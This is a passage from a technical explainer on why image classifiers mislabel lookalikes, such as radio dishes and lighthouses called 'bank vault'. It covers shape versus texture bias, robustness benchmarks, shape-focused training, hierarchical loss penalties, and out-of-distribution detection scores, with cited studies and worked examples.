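| Trained to favour shape | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Part of the reversal is unsurprising, because the retrained networks had only two outputs and the team measured distances between those outputs. The lookalikes would therefore end up near whatever shared their label. But the layer before the outputs showed a similar, smaller change.

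In CLIP, the lookalikes were equally far from both groups, perhaps because its training captions could mention both the cow and the mug.

The results of Bracci and colleagues are compatible with those of Mahner and colleagues if networks group pictures by whatever visual features help to separate their labels. This would group cow mugs the same way that meaning does, but it could group a picture of a lizard among leaves by colour or texture. The two studies also measured different layers. In both networks that Bracci and colleagues tested, the correlation with animal appearance rose to about 0.2 in the later layers, then fell to around zero by the last layer.

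Another study from 2016, *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that CNN features matched people's shape judgements much better than their category judgements, even for 23 objects with ImageNet labels. Results therefore depend heavily on the choice of objects. The cow mugs are a special case, designed so that one kind of resemblance is misleading, so they don't show that networks generally favour meaning over looks.

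### Children who call the moon a ball

Small children also extend words to things of a similar shape. A toddler who has learned "ball" may use it for an orange or the moon, which resembles labelling a radio dish "bank vault". In both cases, the right word may be missing from the vocabulary, and the child may know that the moon isn't a ball but have no other word for it. But the scene network labelled lighthouses "bank vault" even though it had a label for lighthouses, and a child can also point, ask or say nothing. The child may also be responding to local features rather than the whole outline. According to research cited in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, children start to recognise objects by global shape only at 18 to 24 months, and rely on local features before that. Children and networks may therefore make similar mistakes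 for different reasons, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the network arrived at its label.

### Information that the label doesn't use

A similarity measure usually counts all of a network's features, but each label has its own weights for them. In the telescope example, the dish had the features 3, 0 and 1, and the vault door had 3, 0 and 0. Suppose the label "bank vault" gives roundness a weight of 1 and ignores the other two features. The dish and the door then both score 3, although the network has a feature that separates them. If the label also gave "use as an instrument" a weight of −6, the dish would score −3 and the door would still score 3. The dot product between the two pictures is 9 in both cases, so it can't show whether the network would confuse them.

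A scene network may not learn a negative weight between the features of a radio dish and the label "bank vault". Places365 has no label for radio dishes, so training rarely penalises the network for giving one a high vault score. The network could therefore have features that distinguish a dish from a vault door and still label both "bank vault".

Neither Mahner and colleagues nor Bracci and colleagues compared people with a network trained on Places365. But Mahner and colleagues' method could help test the round-shape explanation. They used linear regression to predict each dimension from a network's features, which let them score new pictures for properties such as roundness. Researchers could look for a roundness dimension in the Places365 network and check whether lighthouses labelled "bank vault" score higher on it than lighthouses labelled correctly. They could then remove that dimension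 from the features before the last layer and see whether the label changes. If "bank vault" remained the top label, the network would not need that dimension to make the mistake.

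## Tests on shifted images and attempts to train for shape

Developers can try to train a network to stop relying on the wrong features. Geirhos and colleagues recommended training networks to rely more on shape. They argued that noise, rain and snow easily disturb fine surface patterns but leave an object's shape fairly stable, so a network that uses shape should make fewer errors when images change.

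This argument assumes that the change leaves the object's shape intact and that relying on shape makes a network robust. The first assumption fails when an object turns, because its outline changes. Later experiments cast doubt on the second.

### What the tests change

Researchers have built several extra test sets for networks trained on ImageNet. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) ran an ordinary ResNet-50 on many of them. They used the same computer system and image preparation throughout, because small differences in either can alter the scores.

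| Test set | How it differs from the training photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own test photographs | No deliberate difference | 76.2% |
| ImageNet v2 | New photographs, collected a decade later by the same method | 63.1% |
| ImageNet-C | Added noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, each at five strengths | 41.1% |
| ImageNet-R | Cartoons, paintings, toys and other versions of 200 classes | 36.2% |
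| ImageNet-Sketch | Hand-drawn sketches | 24.1% |

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, so these scores are a baseline and not a guide to current models. Accuracy dropped by 13 percentage points on ImageNet v2 even though its photographs were unaltered.

The sketches are the most direct test of shape, since they keep the contours and remove the usual textures. The corruptions in ImageNet-C mostly damage fine detail. A network that relied on coarse outlines should therefore do fairly well on both, as long as the outlines are familiar.

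### The same objects from odd angles

A bus looks like a long box from the side and nearly square from the front. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how well networks recognise objects despite such changes. They bought detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects with ImageNet labels, mostly vehicles and street objects, and rendered them against a plain background. From ordinary viewpoints, the CNN Inception-v3 labelled 83% of the pictures correctly.

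The team then made three million pictures of each object at random angles, positions and distances, under three kinds of lighting. For the median object, the network labelled 3.09% of the pictures correctly. Accuracy ranged from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.88% for an umbrella.

The study's headline error rate of 97% therefore applies to randomly generated poses, including upside-down buses, and not to photographs people would normally take. The objects were also often small, because the random distances covered a range of 28 units, while the ordinary views were only 4 to 8 units away. Correct answers were much more common when the object was close.

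Distance doesn't explain all of the errors. In another experiment, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses the network had labelled correctly and changed one thing at a time to a random new value. The table shows how often this caused an error for a typical object.

| What changed | Pictures that became errors |
|---|---|
| Tilt forwards or backwards | 83% |
| Tilt to one side | 81% |
| Distance from the camera | 81% |
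| Turn to the left or right | 69% |
| Position up or down | 49% |
| Position left or right | 42% |

A turn of about 8 to 10 degrees was often enough to produce a wrong label.

Some wrong labels seem to match the new outline. The network labelled one photograph of a street sign "spatula", perhaps because both have a flat plate on a long handle. But across the 30 objects, it used 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and wrongly assigned 797 of them with at least 70% confidence. With so many pictures, even very rare errors will occur, so we can learn little from these counts about the most common ones.

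Other networks failed on the same poses. The team tested a ResNet-50 on 1,350 pictures of each object that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. It mislabelled 99.4% of those pictures for the typical object, and 27.7% of its wrong labels matched Inception-v3's. Odd labels can therefore recur across networks trained on the same photographs, so it is more plausible that a second Places365 network would also label lighthouses "bank vault".

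A small extra test used five balls, whose outlines stay the same however they turn. The error rates were 4–5% for three soccer balls, but 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a ping-pong ball. Many of the wrong labels for the volleyball and ping-pong ball were reasonable, such as "golf ball" and "billiard ball" for the ping-pong ball.

All five balls have the same circular outline, so it can't explain the difference between them. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that the black and white pattern of a soccer ball may help, though the variety of soccer balls in the training photographs could also be the reason. If the pattern is responsible, a network sometimes needs surface detail to tell round objects apart.

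Training on the difficult poses helped only a little with new objects. Adding 1,300 mislabelled pictures of each object to AlexNet's training set, as 30 extra classes, cut the network's error rate on random poses of these objects from 99.7% to 6.7%. For seven different objects from the same classes, the error rate fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network may have learned details of the particular 3D models, or used the plain grey background to recognise the added pictures.

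### How Stylized-ImageNet works

Geirhos and colleagues tried to make networks rely on shape by removing useful texture from their training photographs. They called the result Stylized-ImageNet, and made it as follows:

1. Take a photograph from ImageNet and pick a painting at random from a collection of 79,434.
2. Run both through a CNN to get their feature maps.
3. Adjust the photograph's feature maps so that each has the same average and spread as the painting's.
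4. Turn the adjusted maps back into a picture, and give it the photograph's original label.
5. Repeat for every photograph, using one painting each.

For a value x in one of the photograph's feature maps, the third step is

$$x'=\sigma_p\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu_p$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the photograph's map, and μₚ and σₚ are those of the painting's. Suppose the photograph's map has only two values, 2 and 6, so its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2. If the painting's map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the values become 9 and 11. The higher value stays in the same place, which helps keep the object's contours, but the mean and the contrast now come from the painting.

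A lemur might then have the brushstrokes of one painting and a cat those of another. The team picked the paintings at random, so the brushstrokes don't help predict the label. BagNets, which can use only small patches, did very badly on these pictures. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's top five labels included the right one for only 10% of the pictures.

Training on the stylised pictures raised a ResNet-50's shape bias in the cue-conflict test from 22% to 81%. The team also compared four training schemes on ordinary photographs and on ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C score below is an error rate relative to AlexNet's, averaged over 15 kinds of damage. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better.

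| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Error score on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary only | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network trained only on stylised pictures had a much higher shape bias than the ordinary one but did slightly worse on ImageNet-C. It did better on noise, with an error score of 71.2 for one common kind, compared with 79.8 for the ordinary network. But it did worse on out-of-focus pictures (88.8 compared with 74.7) and on changes in brightness (79.0 compared with 56.6).

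Blur leaves coarse outlines mostly intact, so the result for blur is surprising if the network had learned to use them. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network learned to rely on sharp edges. A high shape bias may therefore come partly from relying on crisp local contours.

Training on a mixture of ordinary and stylised pictures reduced the error for 13 of the 15 kinds of damage. This is strong evidence that the mixture helps, since none of the training pictures had the kinds of damage used in the test. It is weaker evidence that learning shape caused the improvement, because the stylised pictures also doubled the size of the training set and made it far more varied.

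### Edge maps against paintings

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tried to separate the effect of shape from that of variety. They used a program to turn photographs into edge maps, which show only the main contours in black and white. Edge maps remove texture without adding the many styles of the paintings.

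The team trained versions of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 20 ImageNet classes. Every version except the ordinary one trained first on altered pictures, then on a mix that included ordinary photographs. All of them reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged photographs, so general ability didn't explain their different results on damaged ones.

The table gives the number of shape and texture answers to 100 cue-conflict pictures, the shape bias calculated from these, and the average accuracy on ImageNet-C's 15 kinds of damage.

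| Altered training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

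Training on edge maps led to four times as many shape answers as ordinary training, but slightly lower accuracy on damaged pictures. Training on the blended pictures gave the best accuracy but only a modest number of shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles makes networks more robust, and that the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product.

The researchers ranked the networks by the number of shape answers, which puts the network trained on edge maps ahead of the one trained on stylised photographs. The usual shape-bias ratio reverses that order. Their conclusion holds either way, because the edge-map network has a high shape bias by both measures and the lowest accuracy on damaged pictures.

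The team also compared two networks that had both learned from stylised photographs, this time with 200 classes. The one that had started with edge maps gave more shape answers (337 out of 880, against 273) but was less accurate on damaged pictures (47.7%, against 52.4%). The team found much the same pattern with ResNet-50 and two other designs. This comparison helps answer the objection that edge maps look so unlike photographs that a network might learn separate features for each, which would make training on edge maps a poor test of whether shape helps with photographs.

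The paintings themselves weren't essential. Using other photographs from the same 20 classes as the source of the styles worked nearly as well.

Another experiment suggests that ordinary training already produces shape features but gives them little weight. Mummadi and colleagues took the network trained on ordinary photographs, kept all its filters fixed, and used stylised pictures to tune only the settings that scale and shift the values in each feature map. The number of shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. Developers may therefore be able to change which cues a network uses without teaching it new ones, which would reduce the computation such training needs. The same method would also make it easy to turn down a feature that separates two similar shapes.

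### Does shape bias predict anything?

Comparing a handful of networks can be misleading, because each training method changes many things at once. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that had the same design and learned only from ImageNet's photographs, but were trained in different ways. The methods included training on altered pictures, newer training recipes, and adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures with tiny changes calculated to cause errors.

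Across the 48 networks, higher shape bias was strongly associated with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs and on sets built to resemble them, with no major exceptions. Using shape may not be the cause, because methods that raise shape bias often train networks on unusual pictures. That training alone could make a network worse at ordinary pictures, as it did for the network trained only on stylised ones.

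Among the adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias of about 50% did best on drawings and other renditions. Among the other networks, shape bias had a moderate positive correlation with accuracy on these pictures, but no significant correlation with accuracy on sets of damaged or unusually difficult photographs. Shape probably helps most with drawings because they lack the usual textures.

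On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 misclassified, only networks with a strong texture bias improved much. But the network with the strongest texture bias, which had a shape bias of 13%, did 10.4% worse than the top network, which had a shape bias of 17%.

Gavrikov and Keuper also filtered photographs to leave only very fine detail that people could hardly see. Even the best networks labelled only about 9% of these images correctly on average. But networks that could still label some of them tended to do better on most of the other tests, except those with adversarial changes. This is evidence against the idea that fine detail is merely a distraction that training should remove.

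The comparison's shape-bias figures come from the same flawed cue-conflict pictures, and the adversarially trained networks were all very similar. Correlations also can't show the effect of changing shape bias alone. But if shape bias were a good general guide to reliability, it should have predicted more than the scores on drawings.

The best cue also depends on the task. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that a preference for shape may not suit medical tasks such as detecting melanoma, and Burgert and colleagues cite similar concerns about medical images. A satellite classifier that identifies crops from the pattern of a field could also lose useful information if it were trained to rely on shape.

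### What shape training could do to the bank vaults

If a radio dish's round outline makes a network label it "bank vault", training the network to rely on coarse shape could make the error more common. This is an inference from how classifiers add up evidence. The robustness studies can't confirm it because their scores measure only how often answers were right, not which wrong labels became more or less frequent.

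In an invented example, a network scores "bank vault" by adding two features, one for a round outline and one for a surface like a vault door's. A real vault door has a value of 3 for each feature. A radio dish has 3 for the outline but only 1 for the surface, because much of it is open mesh. For the dish, the logit for "wind farm" is fixed at 5.

| Weight of the outline | Weight of the surface | "Bank vault" logit, real door | "Bank vault" logit, radio dish | Label for the dish |
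|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | wind farm |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | bank vault |

The second network recognises vault doors just as well, but it no longer uses the surface, which was the only difference between the door and the dish. The ping-pong ball offers some support for this, because its plain surface may have left the network little to distinguish it from other balls.

Shape training could make a classifier less likely to label lighthouses as bank vaults, because lighthouses aren't round from the side. That depends on the classifier learning whole outlines. If it mainly learns sharp local contours, as the poor results on blurred pictures suggest, the curved railings and domed roofs could influence its labels more than before.

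A direct test would be to train two ResNet-50s on Places365, one with ordinary photographs and the other with a mixture of ordinary and stylised ones to train it for shape, and count how often each labels radio dishes and lighthouses "bank vault". Geirhos and colleagues have published the code for making the stylised pictures. If the whole outline matters, the network trained for shape should give that label to more dishes seen from the front and fewer lighthouses than the other network does.

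Researchers could also turn a 3D model of a dish in small steps, using the method of Alcorn and colleagues. The dish looks like a circle from the front and a shallow bowl on a stand from the side, so a label that depends on the circle should disappear as the dish turns. Networks often fail at odd angles anyway, so researchers would need to turn a model of a real vault door by the same amounts to serve as a control.

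### Training that penalises absurd labels

Another approach is to accept that a classifier will make mistakes and try to make them less absurd. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) argues that image classifiers now make fewer mistakes, but that those mistakes are just as likely as before to be absurd or catastrophic, because standard training treats all wrong labels alike.

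One proposed remedy uses a class hierarchy, a tree in which related classes share a branch. The further a predicted label is from the correct one in this tree, the worse the mistake. Earlier researchers had tried this, but it fell out of favour as deep networks became dominant.

One general way to use such distances is to give the network a target that includes some probability for related labels. For a photograph of a lighthouse, the target might be 0.80 for "lighthouse", 0.15 for "water tower" and 0.05 for "bank vault". The penalty is

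$$L=-\sum_i t_i\ln p_i$$

where tᵢ is the target for label i and pᵢ is the network's probability. The standard penalty uses a target of 1 for "lighthouse" and 0 for everything else. The table shows two invented networks that both give "lighthouse" 0.60.

| | Water tower | Bank vault | Standard penalty | Penalty with the graded target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
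| Second network | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

Only the graded penalty is higher for the network that leans towards "bank vault".

Bertinetto and colleagues proposed two simple changes to the standard training penalty and tested them on two large image collections with detailed class hierarchies, one drawn from ImageNet and one of plant and animal species. Both changes did better than earlier methods on several measures, which suggests that such training can make wrong labels closer in the hierarchy to the correct ones.

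How much this would help a scene classifier depends on the tree. WordNet would be a poor choice for the bank vault errors because, on the scale that Recalcati and colleagues used, a lighthouse is closer to a bank vault (0.40) than to a beach (0.29). A network trained on these values would learn to treat "bank vault" as a smaller mistake than "beach" for a lighthouse, although most people would say the opposite.

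MIT CSAIL's division of scenes into indoor and outdoor would work better here, since it separates vaults from lighthouses at the top of the tree. Human similarity judgements, like those used to adjust networks in the previous section, could also replace the tree. For a scene classifier, though, they would need to come from asking people which wrong label is more acceptable for a photograph.

Neither version of the penalty deals directly with the radio dish, because the distance is measured from the correct label and there is no label for dishes. Unless someone adds dishes to the training photographs, the penalty can affect how they are labelled only through what the network learns about other scenes.

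## Tests of whether such errors can be detected

A scene classifier with no label for radio dishes could avoid calling one a bank vault if it had the option of not returning a label. Developers can add this option without retraining the network. They calculate a score for each photograph, usually from the network's outputs, that tends to be high for familiar photographs and low for unfamiliar ones. If the score falls below a threshold they have chosen, the program returns "unknown" or passes the photograph to a person.

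A higher threshold rejects more unfamiliar photographs, but it also rejects more that the network would have labelled correctly. The threshold works better when the score separates these two groups well. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), an early study, found that a threshold on the softmax probability helped only somewhat.

### Three scores

Maximum softmax probability is the probability of the label the classifier chose, and maximum logit is that label's logit. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T, then applies softmax as usual and takes the highest probability:

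$$s_{\text{softmax}}=\max_i p_i \qquad s_{\text{logit}}=\max_i l_i \qquad s_{T}=\max_i\frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}$$

A large T makes the probabilities almost equal. The small differences between them depend mainly on how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits, and hardly at all on how close the second-highest logit is to it. The table compares the scores for two invented photographs, using a classifier with four labels.

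| | Bedroom | Radio dish |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for bedroom, hotel room, beach and bank vault | 6, 6, −6, −6 | −1, −1, −1, 3 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 50.0% | 94.8% |
| Maximum logit | 6 | 3 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 100 | 26.5% | 25.8% |

The dish scores as more familiar than the bedroom photograph on softmax probability, because the classifier splits the bedroom photograph's probability between two labels that fit equally well. The other two scores rank the photographs correctly. Places365 also has overlapping labels. Recalcati and colleagues point out that dressing rooms, beauty salons and closets can share lighting, colours and furniture.

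Maximum logit and temperature scaling can give different results. Adding 10 to every logit raises the maximum logit by 10 but leaves the temperature-scaled score unchanged. In the scene classifier's tests, though, their results differed by at most 0.02 percentage points, probably because the average logit varied little between photographs. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) found that each feature's weights in a network they had trained added up to about zero across the labels, so a feature that raised some logits lowered others by about the same total.

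### Measuring how well a score works

One common measure is the false positive rate at 95% true positives, where "positive" means accepted as familiar. Testers set the threshold so that the program accepts 95% of familiar photographs, then measure the share of unfamiliar photographs it also accepts. A lower rate is better, and a score unrelated to the picture would give a rate of about 95%.

The other measure, AUROC, covers all thresholds at once. Researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold and calculate the area under the curve. This area equals the probability that a random familiar photograph scores higher than a random unfamiliar one:

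$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{familiar}})>s(x_{\text{unfamiliar}})\big)$$

If three familiar photographs score 9, 6 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 5 and 2, the familiar photograph scores higher in five of the six possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. A tied pair would count as half.

### What the scene classifier accepted

Recalcati and colleagues tested six detection methods on the ResNet-50 that had produced the bank-vault labels. Their easiest test used photographs of street numbers, which have little to do with any scene. A harder one used ImageNet photographs, excluding classes that share a name with a scene. Three more used WordNet to decide which ImageNet classes were close enough to a scene to count as familiar.

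The FACETS T1 test used classes from ImageNet and SUN397, sorted by hand into familiar and unfamiliar. An ImageNet class counted as familiar if it appeared in Places365 or typically belonged in one of its scenes. This gave about 74,000 familiar photographs and nearly as many unfamiliar ones.

The table shows the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, with the AUROC in brackets. OODL is a separate classifier that the team trained on features from inside the network.

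| Unfamiliar photographs | Softmax probability | Maximum logit | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street numbers | 22.36% (94.79) | 4.50% (99.02) | 0.37% (99.81) |
| ImageNet, shared names removed | 86.85% (64.40) | 79.67% (69.79) | 80.83% (71.30) |
| ImageNet, sorted by WordNet | 87–89% (62–64) | 81–85% (66–69) | 82–85% (70–71) |
| FACETS T1 | 82.64% (69.56) | 74.19% (75.87) | 82.24% (67.49) |

A program with this threshold would accept about 224 of 1,000 unfamiliar photographs of street numbers using softmax probability, and 45 using maximum logit. For 1,000 unfamiliar photographs like those in FACETS T1, it would accept 826 and 742 respectively.

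If the FACETS T1 example also included 1,000 familiar photographs, the program using maximum logit would accept 950 of them and label 1,692 photographs in total. Of those, 44% would be unfamiliar, compared with 50% if it labelled everything. Its refusals would be more informative, since 258 of the 308 photographs it rejected would be unfamiliar.

More elaborate scoring didn't help. ODIN, which slightly alters each photograph's pixels before applying temperature scaling, accepted 79.11% of the unfamiliar photographs in FACETS T1, compared with 74.19% for temperature scaling alone.

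Some of these acceptances may have been harmless. The team sorted whole classes, though they acknowledge that photographs in one class can show very different scenes. If an object from an "unfamiliar" class is lying on a beach, "beach" is a sensible label, but the test counts it as a false positive.

The labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Maximum logit had a lower AUROC than OODL on the WordNet tests but a higher one on FACETS T1. Recalcati and colleagues suspect that some of their hand-made labels favour the network's biases. They had counted certain animals as familiar, and the network gave high scores to photographs of these animals in settings that didn't match its labels. Accepting these photographs counted as correct, even though the network had labelled them wrongly.

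The same problem affects the lighthouses. Places365 has a "lighthouse" label, so lighthouses are familiar under the team's rule. Accepting a photograph of one therefore counts as a success even if the network has labelled it "bank vault". The radio telescopes were probably among the unfamiliar photographs, but the paper gives no separate scores for them.

### Wrong labels for familiar scenes

A better test for the lighthouses is whether a score can separate correct labels from wrong ones. Recalcati and colleagues tested this on Places365's own photographs. Softmax probability did best, with an AUROC of 77.74%, compared with 70.84% for maximum logit. OODL scored 47.24%, slightly worse than guessing. This is unsurprising because OODL learned only to recognise familiar photographs, and all of these were familiar.

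Softmax probability is better at spotting doubtful labels because it falls when two labels have similar logits. The same property makes it worse at spotting unfamiliar photographs. The bedroom in the first table, for example, is clearly a familiar kind of picture, but the network has an even chance of choosing the wrong label from its top two.

The program still misses most errors. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the correct labels, it also kept 76.33% of the wrong ones. If a network labelled 550 of 1,000 scenes correctly, about the success rate of the Places365 network described earlier, the program would keep about 523 correct labels and 343 wrong ones. This would raise the accuracy of the labels it returns from 55% to 60%.

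Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, also found that softmax probability worked better than maximum logit, using 13 CNNs trained on ImageNet. In their test, a detector had to accept correctly labelled photographs and reject both mislabelled ones and photographs of new kinds of object. Softmax probability had an average AUROC of 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for maximum logit. Maximum logit did worse because it tended to rank mislabelled photographs of familiar objects higher than softmax probability did.

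### Why a lookalike scores as familiar

Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which is that scores such as maximum logit work mainly by detecting that familiar features are missing, not by detecting anything new in the picture. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features. Most unfamiliar objects activate fewer of the learned features, so they get lower logits. In a small network trained on six classes, about ten features exceeded a set strength for an average familiar picture, compared with six for an unfamiliar one.

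To check that these features belonged to the object and not the background, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and trains. They blurred only the object in each photograph and recorded which features changed. They then gave the network 857 photographs of new kinds of object, such as cats and buses, and calculated how much each group of features contributed to the highest logit.

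In the photograph with the lowest top logit, the features that normally detect the object and raise the logit responded weakly, which lowered the score by 6.2 points relative to an average familiar photograph. All other features that changed with the blurring lowered it by about 1.3 points in total. At the other end of the ranking, some new objects activated the familiar features more strongly than the average familiar object did, so the detector rated them as very familiar.

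A radio dish could be one of these. In the earlier example of a network that identified vaults only by their outline, the dish and the real door both had a "bank vault" logit of 6, so no threshold on that logit can separate them.

The blurring experiment can't show whether a round outline has this effect. The blur left the object's boundary in place, so features that responded only to the boundary might not have changed, in which case the method would not have counted them as belonging to the object.

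Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

- Maximum logit should do better than a method that measures how far a photograph's features lie from the average for each class, because that method doesn't limit itself to the features that matter for each label. On ImageNet with a difficult set of new classes, the AUROCs were 73% and 52%.
- Hiding a familiar object should make it look unfamiliar. When they blurred the familiar objects, the AUROC fell from 67% to 54%.
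- Training on additional classes should help, because the network learns more specific features. Adding 80 classes to a network that had to recognise ten raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%.

All three results matched the predictions, though the last may simply be because networks trained on more varied pictures are better at most things. It still suggests that training the scene classifier on ImageNet's objects as well as on scenes might reduce these errors. The network would then need features that separate radio dishes from other things, even if the program still returned only scene labels.

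In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) studied lookalikes more directly, using wildlife photographs. They trained ResNet-50s on 745 bird species, then tested whether maximum logit could pick out species the networks had not seen. For new species from a genus in the training set, the average AUROC was only 68%. Detection was generally better for more distantly related species, but plants and fungi were somewhat harder to detect than animals unrelated to birds, perhaps because plants often appear in the background of bird photographs.

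Lang and colleagues call the confident acceptance of close relatives the "familiarity trap". They measured distance on the tree of species and assumed that close relatives look alike. Their results therefore can't show what happens with a dish and a vault door, which look alike but aren't related.

They also tried training networks to avoid features that related species share, roughly the reverse of training with a class hierarchy. For the closest relatives, this training raised the AUROC from 68.0% to 69.9%, but it made distant species harder to detect.

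### New classes and new looks

Pictures of street numbers differ from those in Places365 in both subject and appearance, so the good results on street numbers don't show which difference affected the scores.

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to separate the effect of unfamiliar classes from the effect of changes in how photographs look. It has 31,807 photographs from 637 classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. The photographs come from the same larger collection as ImageNet's own, so their style is much the same. The team left out living things, whose WordNet categories overlap in confusing ways, and classes that people can't reliably tell from ImageNet's, such as violas, which look like violins.

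Researchers tested nine detectors on ImageNet-OOD and on another set of new classes from a different source. On the other set, the best detector had an AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 84.6% for softmax probability. On ImageNet-OOD, softmax probability scored 79.8%, and no detector beat it by as much as one point. Much of the apparent progress in detecting new objects therefore seems to have come from detecting pictures that looked different.

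In one example, the team zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. A ResNet-50 still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, and the photograph's softmax probability remained higher than those of 95% of the ImageNet-OOD photographs. On two newer scores, it ranked above 99% of those photographs before the zoom but above about 61% afterwards.

The detectors did worse when the familiar objects appeared as the cartoons, paintings and toys of ImageNet-R. Every detector had an AUROC below 50%, meaning that it usually rated an ordinary photograph of a new object as more familiar than a cartoon of a known one. These detectors are therefore poorly suited to catching a sharp daylight photograph of a radio dish, which shows a new object in an ordinary style.

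The team also tried the detectors on networks with random weights, which had not been trained and so gave no basis for telling familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. Several detectors still separated badly blurred pictures from ordinary ones. On ImageNet-OOD, detection scores stayed close to 50%, the chance level expected for an untrained network.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found another fault in the usual tests, which is that many of the pictures show things ImageNet has a label for. They checked 400 random pictures from each of the common test sets for ImageNet detectors, and in a set taken from Places365, 59.5% showed such things. In one photograph, a vision transformer recognised the pole beside an empty desert road, and the test counted this as an error because the photograph was supposed to contain no ImageNet objects. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and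 rejected the picture, which the test counted as correct.

Removing such pictures lowered the false positive rates considerably, in some cases by more than half. The team then built a cleaner set called NINCO, with 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, and checked every picture themselves. Even on this set, many detectors did not consistently improve on softmax probability. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a more recent paper on logit-based scores, describes both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD among its benchmarks.

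These sets were made for networks trained on ImageNet. To make a similar set for Places365, someone would have to check each photograph for recognisable scenes. The set would give a better estimate of how many of the 742 accepted photographs in the earlier example were real failures.

### Whether the scores answer the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores can't solve the problem because a classifier learns whatever features separate its own labels. A classifier trained to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what separates trucks from dogs, and a dog may happen to have the features it uses for trucks.

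They argue that scores based on logits measure how unsure the network is about which label to choose, which can be high for an ambiguous but familiar photograph and low for an unfamiliar one that strongly matches a single label. They also argue that methods based on features, which measure how far a photograph lies from the training photographs, can fail because an unfamiliar object can have nearly the same features as a familiar one. In one of their experiments, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and a distance-based method had an AUROC of only 54% at telling the two apart.

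Larger networks had the same problems. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, more than 60% of unfamiliar photographs on average passed as familiar when thresholds on logit-based scores were set to keep 95% of familiar ones. When Li and colleagues limited the familiar photographs to those with several correct labels, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%.

To estimate the best result any detector could achieve, researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs. Real detectors can't be trained this way because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar photographs they will be given. Even with features from a very large version of DINOv2, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points short of perfect, and the best practical detector did clearly worse.

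That gap matters for the bank vaults because it suggests that a large network's features often contain enough information to separate an unfamiliar object from a familiar one, but that the detector has no way to select the right features. Li and colleagues found that the features most useful for detecting ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on pictures of textures and on wildlife photographs.

A more complex classifier might find differences that the linear one missed. DINOv2 also dates from 2023, so newer models may have better features. In one example, the study treats pictures of striped textures as unfamiliar and reports that the scores couldn't separate them from ImageNet's photographs. But Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that many pictures in that category show zebras, which ImageNet includes, so some of the scores counted as failures may have been correct.

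A broader reply is that the right question depends on the purpose. Someone who wants reliable labels needs to know whether a label is likely to be wrong, and uncertainty between labels is relevant to that. The results on mislabelled scenes partly support this. But it doesn't help when a network confidently labels a dish "bank vault", because there is little uncertainty to detect.

An alternative is to train the classifier with an extra label for "something else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. The network then gave the extra label to bottles and cans but not to hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A scene classifier would probably need training examples of radio dishes, or something very similar, under that label.

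Another method trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated pictures. This improved detection on most tests, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. On the social media pictures that Recalcati and colleagues had in mind, the method could therefore lose correct labels for unusual photographs of ordinary scenes.

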